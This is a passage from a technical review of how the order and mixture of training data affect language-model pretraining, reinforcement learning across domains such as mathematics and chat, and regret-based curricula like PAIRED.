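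The result is not evidence against every changing mixture. RegMix-D chooses each mixture based on its predicted loss at the next switch point, thousands of steps later, so each choice is based on a much longer horizon than in a rule that considers a single step.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Xin and colleagues had only two tasks, so they could sweep the full range of fixed weights. With eleven molecular properties or 26 web domains, a full sweep takes too much compute, so the adaptive method is compared with equal weights or borrowed proportions. An adaptive method can then be useful for finding good weights with less compute, even if a developer could have held those weights fixed from the start.

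The other difference is how much the weights change. They barely moved in most of the translation runs, settled in Gama and Grassi's experiments and were nearly the same at the midpoint of mid-training. Fixed weights can imitate such schedules well. RegMix-D's mixtures varied more. Its offline version cut the share of general web text to 56% in the second segment and raised it again later, while RegMix kept it at 87% throughout. If a changing mixture has an advantage of its own, it is more likely to appear in schedules that vary this much.

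But a schedule of this kind also changes each domain's total exposure, and none of the three studies that favour changing mixtures trained a large model on the time average of its own schedule. Two more runs would help separate the effects of proportions and timing, one with the average mixture held fixed and one with the same mixtures in reverse order. If the average mixture did as well as the schedule over several seeds, the gain would come from better proportions. If it did worse, the timing of the data would matter too.

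## Pretraining experiments that change the timing of the data

Training on the same data in a different order separates the effect of timing from the effect of proportions. In language models, the order changes the losses even when total exposure is equal, and the best order depends heavily on the learning rate, which most developers lower during training.

### English and Russian in equal amounts

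Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian web text. Starting from models trained on equal shares of both languages, they ran 4,000 steps with extra English and then 4,000 with extra Russian, or the reverse, shifting the shares by 15, 30 or 45 percentage points. A control run kept the 50/50 mixture for all 8,000 steps. The two shifts cancel out, so every run used the same amount of each language.

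The table shows the change in each language's loss relative to the control, so negative numbers are improvements. The paper's table and text label the two orders in opposite ways, and the labels here follow the text.

| Steps before the change | English last: English loss | English last: Russian loss | Russian last: English loss | Russian last: Russian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.019 | +0.029 | +0.035 | −0.029 |
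| 8,000 | −0.020 | +0.018 | +0.013 | −0.021 |
| 14,000 | −0.007 | +0.017 | +0.017 | −0.015 |
| 20,000 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.013 | −0.008 |

The language with extra training at the end always improved and the other always got worse, as in the one-parameter quadratic example. The two effects nearly cancelled, and the average of the two losses got slightly worse in six of the eight cases. The order mostly moved the model along a trade-off between the two languages, which a change in fixed weights might also have done. The Lie bracket predicted the direction of the changes at three of the four starting points, even though the runs used Adam.

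The results were more one-sided with 90% English and 10% Russian. Saving the extra Russian for the end lowered the Russian loss by 0.020 to 0.039 and raised the English loss by only 0.001 to 0.004. Even when the two losses are weighted 90/10, their sum was about 0.001 lower than in the control. So the schedule did slightly better than the fixed mixture on the weighted sum that the fixed mixture trains on, although a difference this small could be chance.

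### Moving mathematics within mid-training

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) describes a much larger test, with over 250 runs. The main model has 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of general web text. Every run continued from that model for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% were mathematics. The largest share uses almost the whole mathematics dataset once, so no run repeats data, and overfitting to repeated text cannot explain the results.

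Another experiment used a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters. Each layer has 64 small subnetworks, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers trained the model on 40 billion tokens of general text, then continued training for another 4 or 10 billion tokens.

The experiments compared two families of pre-set schedules. A two-stage schedule uses only general text at first, then switches to a constant mixture. A ramp schedule also begins with only general text, but then raises the share of mathematics steadily from zero. In both families, the developer chooses the final share of mathematics, and the mathematics budget determines when mathematics starts. In a two-stage schedule with a 10% budget, mathematics starts at step 9,000 if its final share is 100%, and at step 5,000 if its final share is 20%. If its final share is 10%, mathematics starts at once,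 which makes the schedule a fixed mixture.

The learning rate either stayed at its peak, fell linearly to a fiftieth of the peak over all 10,000 steps, or began to fall only when mathematics entered the training data. For the 630-million-parameter model, the table gives the lowest final mathematics loss among the two-stage schedules and the final share of mathematics that produced it.

| Mathematics budget | Constant rate | Rate falls throughout | Rate falls once mathematics enters |
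|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.542 (100%) | 1.611 (20%) | 1.539 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.472 (100%) | 1.502 (40%) | 1.448 (100%) |
| 47.75% | 1.422 (100%) | 1.419 (70%) | 1.383 (100%) |

Starting mathematics earlier and mixing it with general text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout training, but putting all the mathematics last worked better when the rate was constant. The mixture-of-experts model showed the same reversal in all three of its main settings.

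### Counting exposure by learning rate

Since the learning rate scales every step, a token near the end of a run with a decaying rate changes the model much less than an early one. Adding up the learning rate over a task's tokens might therefore be a better measure of exposure than counting them. The schedules determine the average learning rate on mathematics tokens, shown here for the 10% budget with a rate that falls throughout the run.

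| Final share of mathematics | First step with mathematics | Average rate on mathematics, relative to peak | Final mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (fixed mixture) | 0 | 51% | 1.620 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 27% | 1.611 |
| 100% | 9,000 | 7% | 1.679 |

This measure explains why placing mathematics at the very end did so badly. The order still matters, though, because the fixed mixture gave mathematics almost twice as much exposure by this measure as the 20% schedule did, yet had a slightly higher loss.

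The constant-rate runs are clearer evidence because every schedule with the same budget has the same exposure by either measure. Yet with the 47.75% budget, the mathematics loss rose as the final share fell, from 1.422 at 100% to 1.441 at 80% and 1.467 at 60%. So the claim that only totals matter fails here, even in its corrected form.

When the learning rate was constant, or fell only after mathematics entered, the schedules with the lowest mathematics loss usually had a higher loss on general text. A fixed mixture with more mathematics could produce a similar trade-off. For example, a fixed mixture with 25% mathematics and a learning rate that fell throughout training reached a mathematics loss of 1.510, using 5.2 billion mathematics tokens. The best schedule with 10% mathematics data overall reached 1.516 with 2.1 billion. Timing is therefore most useful to a developer who has too little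 specialized data to raise its weight without repeating it.

When the rate fell throughout, there was no such trade-off. Both losses generally rose as the mathematics moved later, so the developer had no reason to save it for the end.

### When to lower the learning rate

For each of 19 combinations of model, dataset, budget and data schedule, the researchers next varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19, the lowest mathematics loss came from keeping the rate at its peak well after mathematics entered and lowering it only near the end. For two-stage schedules, the best decay they tried covered the last 40% of the mathematics stage in the 630-million-parameter model and the last 20% in the mixture-of-experts model. The 20% figure also held when they replaced mathematics with computer code.

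With a 10% budget and all the mathematics last, this late decay gave the loss of 1.516, while a learning rate that fell throughout gave 1.679. The difference of 0.163 is more than twice the largest effect of data timing in the runs with a falling rate, which was 0.068. The data schedule that does best under one learning-rate plan may therefore not do best under another.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a similar problem when ordering text by quality instead of subject. With a constant learning rate, training on the best text last clearly beat random order. With the usual decay, most of this advantage disappeared because the steps were small by the time the model reached the best text. They proposed either a milder decay or a constant learning rate with the parameters averaged over several late checkpoints.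 Averaging removes some of the noise without shrinking the steps. On models with 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, these changes raised benchmark scores by 1.64% over random order.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller comparison with a similar result. Extra curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, and slightly hurt when the rate had been falling throughout. But the runs with extra curated data also used more of it in total, so they do not isolate the effect of timing. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), which a later section covers, also reports that the best time to use good data can be well before the end of training.

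In the mixture-of-experts model, a sudden switch to mathematics briefly made the router distribute tokens much less evenly among the subnetworks. A ramp largely avoided this but did not consistently produce a better model. With each schedule's best learning-rate decay, the ramp had the lower mathematics loss in the 4-billion-token setting (1.600 against 1.608), while the two-stage schedule had the lower loss in both 10-billion-token settings.

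### A model of the reversal

The October paper explains the reversal with a model of SGD that is simple enough to solve. Some parameters affect the loss on both kinds of data, some only on general text and some only on mathematics. Every loss is quadratic with its minimum at zero. Each step adds random noise to all the parameters, including those the current data cannot train.

The shared parameters learn equally well from both kinds of data, so only the mathematics parameters depend on the timing. Let $\eta(t)$ be the learning rate at time t and $\gamma(t)$ the share of mathematics. The cumulative learning rate on mathematics after time s is

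$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

For one mathematics parameter with curvature λ and starting value $\theta_0$, the expected final loss is

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\lambda\theta_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(0)}}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{h}{2}\lambda\nu\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds}_{\text{variance}}$$

where ν is the variance of the gradient noise and h is the time between updates. The bias is what remains of the error at the start. The variance comes from noise. A step at time s adds noise in proportion to $\eta(s)^2$, and all later training on mathematics shrinks it by the factor $e^{-2\lambda R(s)}$.

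With a constant learning rate, every schedule that uses the whole budget has the same R(0) and therefore the same bias, so schedules can differ only in variance. Putting all the mathematics last is optimal because it makes R(s) as large as possible at every s, which minimizes the noise left by earlier training.

With a falling learning rate, the bias also depends on timing. Suppose training at the peak rate would leave $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of a parameter's starting error. With the experiment's 10% budget and falling rate, 87% remains if mathematics comes last, 59% with a final share of 20%, and 36% with the fixed mixture. Training on mathematics earlier removes more of the starting error but leaves less mathematics for later, when it could remove noise added more recently, so the best schedule has to balance the two effects.

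The paper proves that putting all the mathematics last is not optimal if the learning rate falls linearly by more than about 37% of its peak and the mathematics budget is not too large. In the experiments the learning rate fell by 98%. With that drop, the theorem holds for any mathematics budget below about 62%, so it applies to all three experiments.

A further result assumes that the curvatures follow a power law and that training is long. The unique best schedule then has three stages, starting with general text alone and ending with mathematics alone. In between, it mixes the two, with a share of mathematics of

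$$\gamma^*(t) = C\,\eta(t)^{-2(b-1)/(b+1)}$$

where C is a constant and b > 1 comes from the power law. The share rises as the learning rate falls. If b = 3, for instance, it doubles each time the rate halves.

The experiments support the predicted reversal better than they support this exact shape, which neither family of schedules includes. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the best two-stage schedules ended with 20%, 40% or 70% mathematics instead of mathematics alone. The language models were also trained with AdamW, while the theory assumes plain SGD.

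### One task at a time or a mixture

This middle stage may seem to contradict the theorem of Rukhovich and colleagues, under which an optimal schedule trains on one task at a time except where P, the bracket's effect on the target loss, is zero. But P is zero everywhere in the October model. If H and G are the Hessians of the mathematics and general losses, the gradients are Hθ and Gθ, and the bracket is

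$$GH\theta - HG\theta = 0$$

because both matrices are diagonal. The flows therefore commute, and the order matters in this model only because of noise and the changing learning rate. The theorem assumes neither.

A falling rate also changes the rule when the bracket is not zero. Suppose again that a schedule moves a weight δ of task 1 from the second half of a short stretch to the first half, where each half has length ε. If the learning rate falls at speed r, the moved training now happens at a rate that is higher by rε. To leading order, the target loss L changes by

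$$\delta\varepsilon^2\left[\eta^2 P - r\,\nabla L\cdot(g_1-g_2)\right]$$

The two terms are of the same order in ε, so the second still matters when the stretches are short. Mixing can therefore be optimal where the two terms cancel, even without noise, and P need not be zero there.

### Small datasets and repetition

In 2023, Choi and colleagues compared a schedule with a range of fixed mixtures. They trained translation models on French alone for 400,000 steps, then on a mixture of French and Romanian for 50,000. By varying the second-phase mixture, they traced the trade-off between French and Romanian loss and compared it with the trade-off under fixed sampling. The scheduled models reached lower Romanian losses than any fixed mixture had, and kept some of their ability in French. The schedule also helped when Hindi replaced Romanian, but not with French and Chinese, which both have plenty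 of data.

The schedule used fewer Romanian examples than the best fixed mixture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. This matters less for the weakest reading of the claim, that some fixed weights could have done as well, because the schedule beat fixed mixtures with a range of Romanian example totals.

However, the improvement was on sentences outside the training set. The schedule's Romanian training loss was noticeably worse, so the result doesn't show that it found a better trade-off between the training losses. Choi and colleagues say the schedule did better on new sentences because training on French gives the model a head start on Romanian, and because a short Romanian phase allows a higher sampling rate before overfitting begins. The best rate for Romanian was 50% in the second phase, compared with 40% under fixed sampling. Restarting the optimiser and learning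 rate without changing the mixture did not produce the improvement, and neither did stronger dropout.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, held the total length of training constant. They trained a model with 150 million parameters for 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens of a target subject (mathematics, code or instruction following). The usual approach puts all the target data after all the general text. They moved some of the general text into the final stage, mixing it with the target data, and this lowered the loss on the target. To match that loss, the usual approach would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the subject.

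They then used a learning rate that stayed high for most of the run and fell only over the last 10%. Mixing in general text now had the same effect as having 1.53 to 2.06 times as much target data. Moving some target data into the first stage too raised this multiple to 4.80 for instruction following and 2.49 for mathematics, but gave no further benefit for code. When three quarters of the code was in the first stage, mixing general text into the final stage no longer helped.

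One pass through the target data takes only 0.1% of training, so unless the model made about 100 passes, the learning rate had already begun to fall before the target data arrived. Mixing also did better in the October experiments when the learning rate had begun to fall before the mathematics arrived. When the decay began with the mathematics, however, mathematics alone was best. In Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning runs, mixing helped even though the learning rate restarted for the final stage. Repetition may explain the difference, because Kotha and Liang's models went through the target data several times and got worse after too many passes.

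They also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models. Mixing in data like that used in the previous training stage improved success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Here the extra data made training longer, so the gains may not come from timing alone.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends using a subject's data as early in training as possible instead of saving it for fine-tuning. Its formula for the loss on new text adds the training loss, which falls with more training, to the gap between training and test loss, which grows as the data repeat. The formula gives the best share of that data for a given amount of compute. Changing the share also changes how often the data repeat, so the advice is about quantity as well as timing. Timing and quantity also change together in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam,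 Goyal and colleagues, 2026), because the models that started on safety data later also trained on less of it.

### When the order makes little difference

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, came close to testing tasks with separate parameters, for which the order of training should not matter. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question answering in one stage and summarisation in another, using separate adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. They tried both orders and also alternated between the stages after each pass through the data.

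| Order | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering first | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| Summarisation first | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Alternating | 70.3 | 40.7 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the nearly equal scores to the separate adapters, since training in one stage cannot overwrite what the other stage's adapters have learned. Their method also allows small changes to the shared parameters, but apparently too small to matter. They did not run the same comparison with one adapter for both tasks, so the order of these two tasks might not have mattered even without separate adapters.

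The effect of order can also depend on the size of the model. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same passages for 300 billion tokens. They compared random order with passages sorted by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by verb variety. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order led to a rise in the loss late in training, while the sorted orders were more stable. The differences were much smaller at 410 million parameters. At 1 billion, they tested only random order and sorting by verb variety, and again saw no sign of a large effect.

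In a small model, putting the passages with the most varied verbs last raised accuracy, and putting them first lost much of that gain. No order was best at everything. In models with up to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, and sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14. Sorting the passages also changed when the models saw code, medical abstracts and ordinary web pages, so the order of the sources may have caused some of these differences.

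## Experiments on domain order in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only prompts and a way to score answers, and the model learns from answers it writes itself. Training on one domain, such as mathematics, therefore changes the answers the model writes in the next domain and what it can learn from them. In pretraining, by contrast, a developer can reorder the text without changing it.

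### How earlier training changes later data

If the mixture of prompts is fixed, training on answers from the current model still optimizes a fixed weighted sum of the average rewards, so this feedback does not by itself refute the claim about weighted sums.

However, feedback affects how much a later stage can learn in a limited time, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. At a pass rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer. If earlier training on a related domain raises the pass rate to 10%, 57% of groups contain one.

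Under token averaging, the weights also change as the model's answers get longer or shorter. With an even mixture of mathematics and chat prompts whose answers start out equally long, tripling the length of only the mathematics answers raises the weight of mathematics in the loss from 50% to 75%.

Many programs also limit how far the model drifts from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. They subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. For a single prompt, the objective and its best solution are

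$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose, as an idealisation, that a first stage uses reward A, a second uses reward B on the same prompts, and both reach their optimum. If the reference stays at the original model $\pi_0$, the final model is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{B/\beta}$, which depends only on the second reward, so the order matters. If the reference is reset to the first stage's model before the second stage, the final model is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{(A+B)/\beta}$ in either order. Training on an even mixture of the two rewards with half the penalty coefficient gives the same model.

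### Mathematics before science

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran the most complete comparison of orders. They used GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with 5,000 prompts each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They trained on mathematics, science and a third domain, in all six orders and as one mixture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with puzzles as the third domain on the left and logic on the right.

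| Order | Maths | Science | Puzzles | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, science, third | 80.5 | 37.0 | 17.1 | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Maths, third, science | 81.8 | 39.4 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 |
| Third, maths, science | 82.8 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, maths, third | 77.7 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| Science, third, maths | 78.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 |
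| Third, science, maths | 79.7 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixed | 79.9 | 41.6 | 21.4 | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Separate model per domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |

Every run with mathematics before science beat every run with the reverse order on both subjects. The average advantage was 4.3 points in mathematics and 8.4 in science. Some of the twelve runs may share their early stages, so they may not be independent tests, but chance is unlikely to explain this result. When training used only these two domains, the mathematics-first run scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the science-first run scored 77.8% and 25.4%.

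One order is better for both tasks here, whereas in the earlier quadratic example swapping the order helped one task and hurt the other. The order therefore does more than trade performance on one task for performance on the other. Resetting a reference model cannot be the cause, because the runs had no KL penalty.

The size of the science effect is harder to interpret. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. All the science training questions were multiple-choice, and later training on mathematics may have weakened the model's habit of choosing an option more than its knowledge of science. That would not explain why mathematics scores were also lower when science came first.

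Mixing the domains improved performance on logic most, and the mixed run beat the model trained only on logic by 7 points. But the logic-only model scored 97.7% in the training logs, almost 10 points higher than in the final comparison, so the apparent gain may depend on how the researchers tested it.

### Chat and mathematics

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared domain orders on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A checker scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model trained to predict human preferences scored the chat answers. Each run made two passes over about 8,500 mathematics prompts and 7,500 chat prompts, either one domain after the other or in an even mixture. One of the three chat tests allows negative scores.

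| | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Llama, maths | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Even mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Even mixture with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

On Qwen, both orders beat the even mixture in both domains, and starting with chat was slightly better. On Llama, the domain trained last had the advantage, and training on mathematics after chat removed most of the chat ability.

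Based on the Qwen runs, Cai and colleagues recommend starting with chat. They measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Training on mathematics usually lowered entropy, and training on chat raised it. A model trained on mathematics first therefore produces less varied chat answers, which are harder for the reward model to tell apart. On Qwen, chat training after mathematics ended 9.6 points below chat training alone, while mathematics training after chat ended only about 1 point below mathematics training alone. The Llama results show that this advice cannot be assumed to hold for another model.

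Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a similar limit when training Qwen3-4B-Base without a KL penalty. Training on chat alone gave a win rate of 61.2% on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers. Adding mathematics lowered the rate to 48.8% when it came before chat and 52.2% when it came after chat. With questions from many subjects in place of mathematics, the rates were 50.1% and 60.4%. In both cases, the model did better on AlpacaEval when chat came first. On a second chat test, it did better when chat came last, but by at most 3 points.

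Stage length also mattered. When Cai and colleagues doubled the length of the chat stage that preceded mathematics, Qwen scored 61.6 in mathematics and 47.2 in chat, close to the best single-domain scores. When they doubled the mathematics stage as well, the chat score fell back to 40.3.

They also trained Qwen on mixtures of mathematics and chat at 1:9 and 9:1. Performance on mathematics improved steadily as its share rose, while performance on chat changed less regularly. Even at 90% mathematics, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. They did not test ratios between these two and the even mixture, where a better one might lie.

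The sequential and mixed runs used the same number of prompts and steps, but they differed in how they penalized drift from the reference model. Sequential runs reset the reference model between stages, while mixed runs kept the original. The listed penalty was 0.001 for chat and for mixtures, and 0.0001 or zero for mathematics. Sequential runs could therefore drift further from the original model, which may explain some of their advantage on Qwen.

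When Qwen was trained on mathematics, then chat, then following instructions, its mathematics score fell to 0.9. With chat first and mathematics second, the score stayed at 59.9. The mathematics-first run also scored only 26.2 on following instructions, against 39.2 for the other order, so its last stage had barely taught that skill. Without a repeat, it is impossible to know whether the mathematics-first order usually fails or this run went wrong.

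Cai and colleagues propose modular surgery, which applies PCGrad separately to each part of the network. It can therefore give more weight to mathematics in one layer and to chat in another, which no single pair of loss weights can do. It improved chat substantially on both models with the same prompts. However, the comparison used only the even mixture, and adding the instruction-following task to plain mixing also raised Qwen's chat score, from 38.0 to 49.3.

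### Joint training and merging

Training a separate model for each domain prevents training in one domain from changing the answers used to train on another. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this approach with joint training on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. All the runs started from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on 14 million examples. The researchers trained five specialists for 400 steps each and combined them, either by merging their parameters or by training one model to imitate all five. The joint run took 1,000 steps on prompts from all five domains.

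The methods scored almost equally over nine benchmarks, with joint training averaging 61.2, imitation 61.6 and the best parameter merge 61.0. Joint training used 58.3% as many GPU hours as the specialists plus imitation, and about 64% as many as the specialists alone. When the five specialists were trained for only 200 steps each, so that total compute was similar, joint training scored 4.15 points higher than merging.

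Preventing the domains from interacting barely improved benchmark scores. One reason may be that the model had already learned basic skills and answer formats in every domain during the earlier fine-tuning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had to teach these from the start.

The models had similar scores but differed when the researchers asked each one to judge its own worked solutions. The joint model scored 58.1 on this task, compared with 81.0 for imitation and 82.3 for merging. The researchers tried one mixture and reported no repeated runs. They did not test domain order, because averaging parameters involves no order.

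### When gradients agree before a harmful step

The comparisons so far show only the results of whole stages. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two consecutive updates in *One Step, One Lead*. In each of 32 repetitions, Qwen3-4B took one step on two mathematics prompts and then one on two chat prompts. The model generated the chat answers after the mathematics step. Lin and colleagues measured harm as how much the loss on other mathematics answers, written by the original model, rose during the chat step.

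In one set of 16 repetitions, nine had gradients that agreed at the starting point (less than 90 degrees apart), but some of those nine still showed substantial harm. Across all 32 repetitions, the rank correlation between gradient conflict and harm was −0.19, whereas a useful warning sign would have a positive correlation. A better predictor was how much the chat step raised the probabilities of tokens that the mathematics step had just made less likely, which had a correlation with harm of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

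The optimiser could explain part of the mismatch. The experiment kept AdamW's running averages between the two steps, so with the usual setting of 0.9, the average gradient used in the "chat" step is 47% mathematics and 53% chat. AdamW then rescales this average for each parameter. The angle between the two original gradients is therefore a poor guide to what the step does. The harm measure also counts a lower probability for a wrong answer as damage. The experiment always put mathematics first, so it does not compare orders, and it updated only 2.5% of the parameters.

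Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found a similar mismatch over full training stages. They trained another four-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost perpendicular in a joint run, yet in the sequential run, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score from 66.5 to 59.9, and training on creative writing lowered it further, to 57.7. Ding and colleagues attribute such drops to curvature, as in the earlier analysis of forgetting, but caution that their theory assumes a fixed loss, while the loss in these runs changes with the model.

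A short final stage of mathematics training restored the score to 66.0 and changed the other three scores by less than 0.6 points. Much of the seemingly lasting effect of domain order was therefore quick to reverse.

Lin and colleagues built a training method on their result. At each step, the method gives one domain extra weight and discourages the model from undoing the previous step's changes. On an even mixture of four domains, it raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score from 43.0 to 48.2. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 with the method and 35.1 with the plain mixture, but adding a KL penalty to the plain mixture gave 37.0 without changing the domain weights. Using only the rotating weights gave 36.0. Modular surgery scored 32.7 on this model, below the plain mixture.

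### Comparing the orders with fixed mixtures

The table shows how closely the researchers matched their runs and how many fixed mixtures they tried.

| Study | Steps and prompts | Repeated runs | Fixed mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 prompts per domain; total steps for the mixed run not stated | None reported | One |
| Cai and colleagues | Equal for sequential and even-mixture runs | None reported | Three |
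| *To Mix or To Merge* | 1,000 joint steps against 2,000 or 1,000 separate steps | None reported | One |
| Lin and colleagues, two updates | Equal in every repetition | 32 | None |
| Lin and colleagues, full training | Same four-domain data for every method | None reported | One |
| Yin and colleagues | Sequential runs had twice as much training | None reported | One per pair of domains |
| Ding and colleagues | Each stage trained to convergence | None | One |

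None of the studies reports matching the number of tokens, which would be difficult because answer lengths change during training. The text of Yang and colleagues' paper gives the length of their runs as 15 passes over the data, but the listed settings give six.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the mixture did better on every domain than all six orders with science before mathematics. The six orders with mathematics first beat the mixture on mathematics but lost to it on the other two domains. This is an ordinary trade-off, and a mixture with more mathematics might have matched those six orders. The experiments are good evidence that some orders are worse than others, but they do not show that any order is better than the best mixture.

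Two sequential runs improved on a mixture more broadly, but they used more training. Yin and colleagues' run with mathematics first scored 83.2% on MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 81.0% for their half-and-half mixture. It also beat the mixture on both chat tests. Ding and colleagues' sequence with the extra mathematics stage beat joint training in three of four domains.

Cai and colleagues' Qwen experiment is the best candidate for an effect that no fixed mixture reproduces. Both orders beat the even mixture in both domains after the same number of steps, by 1.1 to 1.5 points in mathematics and 0.3 to 3.0 in chat. However, these results came from single runs with different penalties, and the experiment included no mixture between 10% and 50% mathematics or between 50% and 90%. On Llama, the even mixture gave a better compromise than the two orders. It scored 23.4 in chat, while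 a straight line between the two orders' results gives a chat score of about 15 at the same mathematics score.

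## Curricula over games and simulated environments

A simulator that generates mazes or terrain can produce more tasks than any training run could use. Developers often let a program choose the next task based on how well the agent (the model in training) is doing. Researchers call this adaptive schedule a curriculum, and each generated maze or terrain a level. The usual baseline, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed distribution, so the agent trains on a fixed weighted sum of its expected scores on the levels.

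### Choosing levels by regret

A curriculum that selected mazes by the agent's lowest scores would favor impossible ones, where the agent learns nothing. Selecting by regret, the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's score, avoids this. If the agent scores 0.2 in a maze where 0.9 is possible, its regret is 0.7. In an impossible maze, its regret is zero.

The best achievable score on a level is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which estimates it with a second agent. A teacher network builds a level, and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the main agent's average. Training rewards the teacher and the second agent for widening this gap, and the main agent for narrowing it.

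If faster solutions score higher, the gap between the two agents' scores is largest on the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve, so the mazes get harder as the main agent improves. On a human-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose teacher minimised their score and none for agents trained on random mazes.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that generates levels at random, stores the most useful and replays them. The probability of replaying level i is

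$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

The first term gives more weight to levels with high scores for learning potential, and β controls how strongly. The second gives more weight to levels the agent has not played recently, where c is the current episode and $C_i$ is the last one on level i. Suppose the store holds three levels, ranked first, second and third by score, and the agent last played them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, their probabilities are 41%, 25% and 34%.

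These probabilities depend on the training history as well as the agent, so the updates, like FAMO's, cannot be the gradient of a function of the parameters alone.

### The equilibrium result

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED has a single objective at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the teacher and the second agent are also giving their best joint response to the main agent, the main agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) solves

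$$\min_\pi \max_{\text{level } i}\,\big[V_i^* - V_i(\pi)\big]$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is its score on level i and $V_i^*$ is the best achievable. The proof treats the teacher and the second agent as one player whose gain is the main agent's loss. In such a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy minimises the most that the opponent can gain, which here is the worst-case regret.

The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues note that it may not. Without the joint-response condition, they guarantee only that the main agent does at least as well as the second agent on every level, which could be true even if both agents perform poorly.

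Worst-case regret is a largest-loss objective like those discussed earlier, with each level's lowest attainable loss subtracted. It is not a fixed weighted sum, but at equilibrium the main agent's policy is a best response to the teacher's final mix of levels, so that policy also maximises the sum of returns weighted by that mix.

But other policies may score just as well under those weights. Suppose each level has a hidden variant, A or B, and the agent scores 1 for guessing it correctly. Guessing A and B equally often gives a regret of 0.5 on both variants, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. The teacher's equilibrium mix is 50/50, and under that mix every way of guessing averages 0.5.

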